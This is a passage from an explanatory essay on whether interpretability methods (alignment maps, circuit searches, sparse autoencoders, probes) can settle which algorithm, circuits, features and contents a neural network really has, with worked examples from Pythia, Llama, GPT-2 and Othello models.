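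Suppose we copy the first coordinate from a source run into a different base run. The resulting mixture never occurs otherwise, so we are still free to choose which activation vector φ⁻¹ maps it to. We know what the algorithm would output, because the first coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. By the third assumption, some activation vector makes the rest of the network produce that output. Networks are continuous, so all the vectors in a small region around it do too. That region contains uncountably many vectors and there are only countably many mixtures, so we can assign each mixture a different vector. We repeat this for every layer, then extend φ to the remaining vectors.

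Like Chalmers's input memory, the coordinates record the whole input, and the map looks up the required answer. Cummins wanted to exclude such interpretations when he required that a scheme leave the calculation to the machine. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts doesn't exclude them, because the parts are now coordinates of φ and not regions of the machine. If we allowed only groups of units to count as parts, the network that needed a rotation would not implement the three-comparison algorithm either, although it seems to be a good example of implementation.

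### Random networks that pass the test

The proof does not strictly apply to real computers, where each activation has only finitely many possible values. It also doesn't show that anyone could find the map. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to find one by training reversible neural networks as alignment maps.

They began with the same/different task. Each of the four objects was a list of four numbers, and a small trained network got over 99% of the answers right. With linear maps, the three-comparison algorithm fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones, which might suggest that the comparisons are easiest to find early in the network. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where the comparisons were. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a task with two possible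 answers.

The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on a task called *indirect object identification*. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a complex enough map, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size.

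The experiment shows that training can produce an alignment map that passes interchange tests by steering the network to the required answers. A high score is therefore evidence about the network only if we have reason to think that the map isn't responsible for it. The experiment doesn't show that a random language model identifies indirect objects. The theorem doesn't cover such a model, because the model can't do the task. Nor does the model meet the definition of implementation, which also requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes. No alignment map can make them agree in that case, because without an intervention φ⁻¹ undoes φ.

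Learning a map can also fail. One algorithm for the same/different task copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small, since further tests suggested that the layer contained the information.

The results over the course of training are more informative about the networks. The largest Pythia model began to master the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This suggests that training puts the relevant information into a simpler form. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see this as support for the linear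 representation hypothesis, but said they couldn't justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even they may have learned some of it.

### Allowing only linear maps

The easiest way to avoid the theorem is to forbid the maps it needs, and much current research does so. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) searches for variables with linear maps that pick out a small subspace, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps with a limit on how much they can stretch a vector. Besides being convenient, linear maps find variables that the rest of the network could easily use, since a unit can read linearly encoded information with a single weighted sum. Reading the coordinates in the proof would instead take an enormous lookup table, which no later layer contains.

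But networks can use information that is not linearly encoded. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn to repeat a list of symbols by storing each symbol as the direction of a vector and its place in the list as the vector's magnitude. Linear maps cannot separate these variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable encoded this way in a large pretrained language model, though researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find one. Restricting the maps to linear ones is a reasonable bet about how networks work, but it isn't part of what it means to implement an algorithm.

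Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that it also lets in some false positives. For example, a language model might have a unit, *n*, that makes the next verb plural when it is positive and singular when it is negative. We add a unit, *g*, that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one and has no connections to anything later. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so *n* is −1 for both. Our alignment map is *u* = *g* + *n* and *v* = *g*, which we can reverse with *g* = *v* and *n* = *u* − *v*.

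| Subject | *u* | *v* | *g* | *n* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Singular |
| The woman | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Singular |
| The man, with *u* from the woman | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | Plural |

Copying *u* makes the verb plural, so the model appears to have a feature that links feminine subjects to plural verbs. But *g* affects nothing. The map uses *g* to tell the sentences apart and *n* to change the verb, and it creates the link between them. The paper calls this a *parasite feature*. (In ordinary use, the model still gives the woman a singular verb, so the link shows up only when we copy between sentences that differ in gender.)

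The researchers found a parasite feature of this kind in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. They also found a more plausible-looking one in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy and might be expected to have a variable for carrying the one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates succeeded. When the researchers deleted those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with an average of 99.12% when they deleted two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using the variable, but not proof, because the model could have compensated for the loss in some other way. The researchers also proved that rotations alone can find parasite features, under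 stricter conditions.

In each case, one direction carries the information and another controls the output, but the model doesn't use the first to set the second. Harding's criteria for representation require the system itself to use the information. An interchange intervention cannot fully test this, because the alignment map may supply a connection between the two directions that the model lacks.

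### Charging for complexity

We could allow complex maps but count their complexity against them. Researchers had a similar debate about *probes*, small models trained to read some variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable instead of reading it. Proposed remedies included testing how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how many bits are needed to describe it, but the debate ended without agreement.

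Penalizing length does exclude the map in the proof. That map contains an entry for every input and every mixture, so it is longer than a simple table of the algorithm's answers. We can hardly learn how the network works from such a map, since the table gives the same answers in less space without the network. But excluding this map doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, which we would need to know to choose between a linear map that scores 90% and an eight-layer map that scores 100%. Length also depends on the language we use to describe the map, since any strange function is short in a language that has a word for it. Lewis's natural properties might favour one language, but Chalmers's doubt about natural states applies here too.

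A comparison with random networks is less arbitrary. If a map scores 100% on a network that has learned nothing, the same score on a trained network is no evidence of what that network has learned. By this standard, the eight-layer map's score is no evidence about Pythia, but the linear map's score is some evidence, because it was much higher after training. The comparison shows that training made a variable easier to find, but not that the network uses that variable, since training could also create the directions that a parasite feature exploits.

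### Judging maps by what they predict

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion but deny that it is a serious problem. In their view, a network really does implement every algorithm the theorem covers, because the map gives us a way to control the network, at least in principle. But most of these implementations explain very little. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as how it behaves on a fixed set of inputs.

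Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. If she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows. The list in the proof has no entry for arrows, so it gives us no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues found a similar limit in that the map's accuracy was low when the test sentences about indirect objects contained names that were not in its training data. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira. They think this partly justifies linear maps, and that other kinds of system may need other restrictions.

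This is the best motivated of the three restrictions, because we don't get to choose whether a prediction comes true. It can also expose parasite features. If Llama used the carry variable that the map found, deleting it should have made many sums come out wrong, but it didn't. The circuit with *D*₁ and *D*₂ fails in the same way. If it compared the shapes to reach its answer, interfering with *D*₁ alone should sometimes change that answer, but the output only copies *D*₂.

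It is harder to say how new the inputs must be. The maps for random language models did well on new sentences as long as the names were familiar, so they would have passed a weak test of generalisation. Geiger, Harding and Icard also hold that a good explanation depends on the goals and interests of the people who want it. If content depends on the best explanation, it may then depend on our interests too, much as Egan's gloss does. They could answer that our interests only determine which question we ask. Once we ask about arrows, the three-comparison algorithm either predicts the answers or doesn't, whatever we want. That is a good answer unless two rival algorithms make the same predictions about every new input, every kind of damage and all further training, in which case we could not use prediction to choose between them.

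## Whether a trained network has one correct division into circuits and features

If two rival algorithms can pass every test of prediction, they are easiest to find in a network small enough for a computer to try every candidate part. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on logic gates. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each and a single output.

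### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they started with circuits, which they define as any part of the network with at least one path from an input to the output. They called a circuit perfect if it still gave every right answer after they deleted the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each unit in the circuit as a logic gate that fit the unit's activations. In the second, they started with an algorithm for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched its variables under interchange interventions.

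The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 gate readings each, or 45,543 readings in all. The second search tried only two algorithms and still found 159 perfect mappings after leaving out redundant ones, including some for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network of the same size, and the list shows how one circuit can have so many. A unit in the second hidden layer has three levels of activation, and a reading has to count each level as 0 or 1:

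| Inputs | Unit's activation | If the middle counts as 1 | If the middle counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Lowest | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | Highest | 1 | 1 |

If the middle level counts as 1, a 1 from the unit means that the inputs match, and the output unit can reverse that value. If the middle level counts as 0, a 1 means that both inputs are 1, and on one such reading the output does not depend on this unit and equals the value of the neighbouring unit. Shagrir's device with three voltage ranges has the same ambiguity, but here it arose through training rather than design.

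Méloux and colleagues call two explanations *incompatible* if they explain the same behaviour and come from the same kind of search, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The definition excludes harmless cases, such as a detailed and a rough description of the same mechanism.

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one gate reading. The true number of readings is higher, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

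Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. The drop is probably because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare components.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in it. All of them lie in its last few layers, which are about as small as the XOR networks, so the count doesn't measure how many explanations the whole network has. But the result shows that the problem can arise with real images as well as with logic gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small networks, again found many more equivalent circuits when the hidden layers were wider.

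### How many of these explanations conflict

The counts overstate the disagreement, because a part of a network that can produce the behaviour alone may be one of several such parts that the whole network uses at once. Similarly, if an aeroplane can fly on either of its two engines, each engine is a sufficient "circuit" for staying in the air, but when both are running, both keep the plane up.

Some of the rival algorithms differ only in their labels. In the second XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas fitted. One computes "at least one input is 1, and not both are", and another computes "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". They use the same two units and differ only in which activations count as 1, as with the gate that computes either AND or OR. The network also has two duplicate units for "at least one input is 1". The algorithm can use either, and a complete description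 of the network would mention both.

Other readings differ only about situations that never arise. Two of the 24 readings imply different outputs when both units feeding the output unit are at 0. No input to the network produces that combination, so watching the network run can't settle which reading is correct. This is underdetermination that a researcher could resolve by setting both units to 0 and looking at the output.

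In the unit with three levels, by contrast, the middle level has its own effect, because the output unit multiplies the activation by a weight. No experiment can determine whether the middle level is a 0 or a 1, so there may be no fact about which gate the unit computes. There is still a fact about what each of the three levels does downstream. The indeterminacy comes from describing the unit as a gate with only two values.

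### More features than units

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. Many researchers look instead for features and hope to describe circuits in terms of them. Single units make poor features because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) describes it as the hypothesis that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions.

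Suppose a layer with two units has to represent cats, dogs and horses. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. A later unit detects one of the animals by using that animal's direction as its weights and replacing a negative weighted sum with zero.

| Animals present | Activation vector | Cat reading | Dog reading | Horse reading |
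|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one animal, works less well for two, and fails for three. Superposition therefore suits features that are *sparse*, meaning that only a few are present at a time. A layer with thousands of units can hold a vast number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

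A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector *x* from the network under study, computes a list of strengths *f* for a large dictionary of directions, and rebuilds the vector from them:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

The columns of *W*_d are the directions in the dictionary, and σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower

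‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*).

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. *S*(*f*) penalizes using many directions, or using them strongly, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the popular TopK version, σ keeps only the *k* largest strengths, so no penalty is needed.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the photographs it is trained on as well as on the network. In the cat-and-dog network from the first section, the activation vector for a lone cat is (1, 1). Describing this vector takes both units, or just the cat direction if the dictionary contains it. If most photographs show a single animal, training will therefore favor the cat and dog directions. If most show both animals, whose vector is (2, 0), training will favor a direction along the first unit.

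However, the answer does not depend on use, because the objective includes only the layer's activations, not their later effects. A sparse autoencoder would list the dog direction even though nothing downstream in that network uses it.

### Different seeds and different sizes

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, which a number called the *seed* determines. If a layer has one correct dictionary and the method finds it, the seed should make no difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched up the two dictionaries as well as possible and counted a feature as shared if its two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular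 ones.)

Two dictionaries trained from different random seeds on a layer of a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 directions, they shared 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features seemed meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary responded to something else.

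This disagreement may be partly a weakness of the training. The objective has many *local optima*, solutions that no small change improves, and different seeds can lead to different ones. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap, and that an older type of autoencoder, which penalizes the total strength of feature activations, was more consistent across seeds. But larger dictionaries overlapped less, so building bigger autoencoders is unlikely to solve the problem.

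The size of the dictionary also changes which features appear. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size yields a set of features that is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that the features don't break down into simpler ones. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features, such as one for the phrase "make sure", improved the smaller autoencoder's accuracy, so its dictionary had been incomplete. Others reduced its accuracy because they repeated information the smaller autoencoder already had.

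Larger dictionaries contain combinations of features as well as features that smaller ones miss. Suppose a layer encodes three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six directions, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each colour-shape pair, uses only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a single direction for "blue square" over separate directions for "blue" and "square", even if colour and shape vary independently.

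Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the directions, so these breakdowns were partial.

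"Blue square" and "blue" can both accurately describe the information in a layer. They conflict only as claims about which items the network uses, which depends on how later layers respond. If those layers respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, "blue" is a better candidate for a vehicle than "blue square". Sparsity doesn't show whether they do. Leask and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against using sparsity to choose the level of detail, but weak evidence that no level fits the network best.

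### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. They had a language model write a description of each feature, then tested how well the description predicted which words would activate the feature. In many settings, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control experiment that used the trained model but gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

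A random network can seem to have meaningful features because text is already sparse. Suppose the vector entering a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *D* is a dictionary and *z* contains only a few non-zero strengths. If the layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, the result is *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has a new dictionary, *WD*, but the same sparse strengths, *z*. An autoencoder can therefore still find a feature that responds to a particular word. Heap and colleagues showed that random layers that also replace negative totals with zero may preserve this structure or strengthen it, but they did not establish which effect explains their main result.

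This result is evidence that the test is weak rather than that the vehicles are indeterminate, because the trained and random models differed in ways that the scores missed. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while in random models they mostly kept responding to one word or a few. A sensible description of a feature is therefore no evidence that the network learned it.

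A better test is whether the same features reappear when training is repeated. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with different random seeds on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of an autoencoder's features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When the researchers used a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features mostly disappeared.

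These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, though the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even after the autoencoder had trained on 10 billion words and word fragments.

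### Planes and circles

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features changed from run to run but together occupied much the same region of activation space. To see how this could happen, they made artificial data from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were spread throughout the space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 spread-out directions almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

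We can describe any point in a plane using any two directions that aren't parallel. For example, we can give a position in a field by its distances north and east, or north-east and north-west. Many different sets of directions can therefore rebuild the same data. The researchers used 20 particular directions to make the artificial data, so there is a fact about which directions are correct, but the data underdetermine it. They partly recovered those directions by grouping the examples in which only one unstable feature was active.

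In a real network nobody chose the directions, so the best reason to call one set correct would be that later layers use only those directions. If later layers respond to positions anywhere in the plane without singling out any directions, then the plane is a vehicle, but there is no fact about which directions in it are vehicles. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all unstable features in language models arise this way.

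Curved structures raise the same issue. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies *manifolds*, smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Activations for the days of the week lie along a loop. The model uses this arrangement, since gradually moving an activation from Wednesday to Thursday smoothly changes the probabilities of the model's answers.

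An autoencoder has to cover such a loop with straight directions. It may assign several directions to neighbouring stretches, and another run may divide the loop at different points. Bhalla and colleagues regard the different divisions as equally valid, and suggest that researchers look for whole shapes instead of single directions. If they are right about the days of the week, there may be no single correct answer to which directions are the network's real features, although the loop itself is as determinate as anything in the network.

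### When the answer is unique

Mathematicians call something *identifiable* if the data would settle it, given certain assumptions. Even a fixed dictionary doesn't guarantee this for the features active at a particular moment. Take four directions of length 1 in a layer with three units:

- *a* = (1, 0, 0)
- *b* = (0, 1, 0)
- *c* = (0.5, 0.5, 0.71)
- *d* = (0.5, 0.5, −0.71)

The activation vector (1, 1, 0) equals both *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. Both sums use two directions at the same strength, so we can't use sparsity to choose between them. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved more generally that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations just as accurately but sometimes activates different features.

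The standard remedy is to exclude such coincidences. Suppose every activation vector combines at most *k* directions, and no combination of 2*k* or fewer directions adds up to zero unless all the strengths are zero. If two lists of strengths, *z* and *z*′, give the same vector, *D*(*z* − *z*′) = 0. But *z* − *z*′ involves at most 2*k* directions, so it must be zero, and the two lists are the same. In the example, *k* is 2 and *a* + *b* − *c* − *d* = 0, so the condition fails. Checking every combination is impractical for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues use a stronger kind of condition but require it only for combinations that occur, and they report that dictionaries learned in practice approximately satisfy it.

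*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines whether a network's features match the variables that produced its data. It considers a classifier whose inputs depend on hidden variables *z*, such as the size and colour of an object. The paper assumes that each label has a score, given by *W*\**z*, and that the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The network turns the input into activations *h*(*z*) and computes its own scores as *Uh*(*z*).

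If the network predicts the probabilities perfectly, its scores must equal the true ones, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. So *Uh*(*z*) = *W*\**z*, and the part of the activations that affects the scores must be a linear function of *z*. Perfect prediction requires at least as many units as there are independent dimensions in the true scores. Zhou and Klindt prove that with fewer units, the best activations are generally not linear in *z*.

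"Linear" still leaves a great deal open. A network whose units hold the sum and the difference of *c* and *d* meets the condition as well as one that gives each variable its own unit. To go further, Zhou and Klindt assume that the variables are sparse and that no combination of up to 2*k* of them is invisible to the classifier. We can then recover each variable, even if there are more variables than units. They also prove that each unit will represent exactly one variable if there are as many units as variables, activations can't be negative, and the network keeps them as small as it can. (This second result needs a particular kind of sparse data.)

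A language model's outputs can fix some relations among its internal states without fixing which directions are its features. In some models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues proved in *All or None* (2024) that, under suitable conditions, if one model has a linear property like this, so does every model of the same type that assigns the same probabilities to the next word.

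All these guarantees depend on assumptions. Zhou and Klindt's theorems apply to networks that have reached the best possible solution, on data that come from such variables. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can produce a reconstruction even when the features violate the assumptions. A successful reconstruction of the activations is therefore not evidence that the assumptions hold.

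### Ways of breaking a tie

The simplest way to choose among circuits is to prefer the smallest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because having one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity didn't identify a single circuit. In the follow-up study, training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit. The blue square example shows that sparsity can also favour the wrong features.

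Stability is more useful for filtering features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and built a new dictionary from them. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. But a procedure would also be perfectly stable if it always reported the individual units or always made the same mistake. We should therefore doubt that a feature is a vehicle in its own right if it keeps disappearing, but we still need to find out whether the network uses the features that reappear.

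Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter causal criteria. An explanation might have to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. An explanation that mentioned only one of the two engines would then have to show that the other made no difference. Testing whether later layers respond to a direction would show that the dog direction is unused. Interventions also need safeguards, because almost any algorithm can pass if the alignment map is flexible enough. And no causal test can distinguish between two sets of directions in a plane if later layers respond to both in the same way.

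Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state what they are trying to find, which interventions they allow, and which answers their evidence can't distinguish. Suppose sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts. Researchers can then identify a feature that combines them, but not one for sentiment alone. New texts in which sentiment changes and topic doesn't might separate the two. A claim that includes these details makes clear whether more evidence could help, and it is more informative than a report that "the" sentiment feature has been found.

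### Prediction and control without uniqueness

We could also accept an explanation that works, even if it isn't unique. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing its size to suit the task. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

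Méloux and colleagues give an example of this attitude from network research. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had objected that an intervention may work by activating a "dormant" pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and so mislead researchers about the network's mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that the explanation could still predict and control the network's behaviour. That is a good answer if the goal is control, but it doesn't address the objection if the goal is to find out what the network does when nobody intervenes.

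Joshi and colleagues add that we can't infer from a method's success in one setting when it will succeed in another. A circuit may account for a model's refusals on the test questions but fail to account for its refusals on new ones. Knowing which parts the model uses would give us some reason to expect the explanation to hold in other settings, even if several descriptions of those parts were equally good.

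For some purposes, it matters more that a list of features is complete than that it is unique. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so check, for example, that it will never lie. Two complete lists might both serve this purpose, even if they divided the activations differently. But a single dictionary of features may leave out some that another would include, and one of those could be involved in lying.

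## Whether a feature represents one thing rather than another

A complete list of a model's features would not help us check for lies unless we knew what each feature represents. Suppose everyone agrees that a certain direction is a vehicle, and that a language model's activations usually move along it when the subject of a sentence is plural. The direction might represent that the subject is plural, that a plural verb is due, or that the sentence mentions several things.

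### Harding's criteria as tests

Harding splits a system into an upstream part, which turns an input into an activation vector, and a downstream part, which turns that vector into an output. Let *Z* be a property of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. She proposes that the activations represent *Z* if they carry information about *Z*, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation vector could in principle misrepresent *Z*. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a full definition.

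Her tests use probes, which researchers train on activation vectors paired with the correct labels. A probe takes in *h*(*s*) and outputs a probability for each label, written *g*_Z(*h*(*s*)). A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and turns the sums into probabilities.

**Information.** The information that the activations carry about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*),

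the uncertainty about *Z* minus the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known. A probe's average loss on new inputs can't be lower than *H*(*Z*|*h*), so a good probe puts a floor under the information. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

**Use.** To test for use, a researcher applies an intervention *a* that makes the activations less informative about *Z* and leaves everything else alone. For every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the way the downstream part reads *Z*, the uncertainty must rise:

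*H*(*g*_Z(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > *H*(*g*_Z(*h*(*s*))).

For every other property *Y*, the probes must give nearly the same answers as before:

*D*_KL(*g*_Y(*h*(*s*)) ‖ *g*_Y(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) ≈ 0.

*D*_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The system uses the information if blurring it makes the output worse in the way we would expect. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses grammatical number, blurring that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" might also count as worse, but it would not be evidence that the model uses number.

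The test for misrepresentation changes the activations to push the probes' answers towards the true label, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT accepts "John danced waltzes across the room" only after a researcher corrects the part of speech of "waltzes" in its activations, the original activations misrepresented the word.

Harding stipulates the task, so a state represents something only relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* objects that a general account of representation should avoid this. The stipulation is a minor problem when training makes the task obvious, as with predicting legal moves in a game. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets requirements close to Harding's information and use criteria, but finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes.

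### Why decoding is weak evidence

A probe's success shows only that the information criterion is met. A network's layers preserve nearly everything about the input, so a powerful probe, like a flexible alignment map, can compute almost any property itself. To guard against this, researchers can try the probe on an untrained network or use a *control task*, in which they give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. A probe that can learn the random labels must be memorising them, so its success with real labels is weak evidence about what the network represents.

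Neither safeguard deals with the choice of labels. A researcher who trains a probe on "plural subject" and "singular subject" will get answers in those terms, even if the network encodes only which form of the verb comes next. The probe will still score well, because the subject's number matches the verb's form in most sentences.

Harding therefore uses probes only as stand-ins for whatever the downstream part of the network does with the activations. She suggests favouring probes that are linear and small, because these are more plausible stand-ins, but she treats both preferences as open to correction.

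### Erasing one property and disturbing another

A popular test for use is *iterative null space projection*. Researchers train a linear probe for *Z*, flatten the activations along the directions it reads, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. If the model then does worse, they conclude that it was using *Z*. Harding argues that this conclusion is unsafe because nothing in the method prevents it from also removing information about other properties.

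Suppose a layer has two units and its activation vector is (1, 0.5). A probe for number reads the direction (1, 0), and a probe for sentence structure reads the direction (0.6, 0.8).

| | Activation vector | Number score | Structure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasing number | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| After erasing number | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |

The directions for grammatical number and sentence structure overlap, so erasing number also removes more than half of the structure score. In Harding's example, BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and it correctly assigns a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". A researcher erases number, and BERT then gives both verbs equal probability, as the researcher predicted. But the same result would follow if the intervention had scrambled the sentence's structure, leaving BERT unable to identify which noun was the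 subject.

Some researchers compare the damage from erasing number with the damage from erasing as many randomly chosen directions. This rules out the possibility that any erasure would have done as much damage. It doesn't distinguish number from structure, since erasing number also does more damage than a random erasure to any property that overlaps with number.

Harding suggests changing the activations in small steps that alter the output of the probe for *Z*, while penalising any change in the outputs of probes for other properties. This is an improvement, but it protects only the properties that someone has trained a probe for. Her argument is theoretical, so it does not show how often erasure has misled researchers in practice.

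### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-studied case of rival contents involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random legal games. The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3", without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. It hadn't simply memorised games, because a network trained without any games that began with C5, a quarter of the possible games, still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

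The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the figure of about 27% for probes of an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer was wrong on as few as 1.7%. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Their probes reported whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was enough:

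| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The pattern follows from simple algebra. For an occupied square, let *c* be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let *m* be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Then *m* = *tc* and *c* = *tm*.

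| Turn | Disc | *t* | *m* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black's | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| White's | Black | −1 | −1 | 1 |
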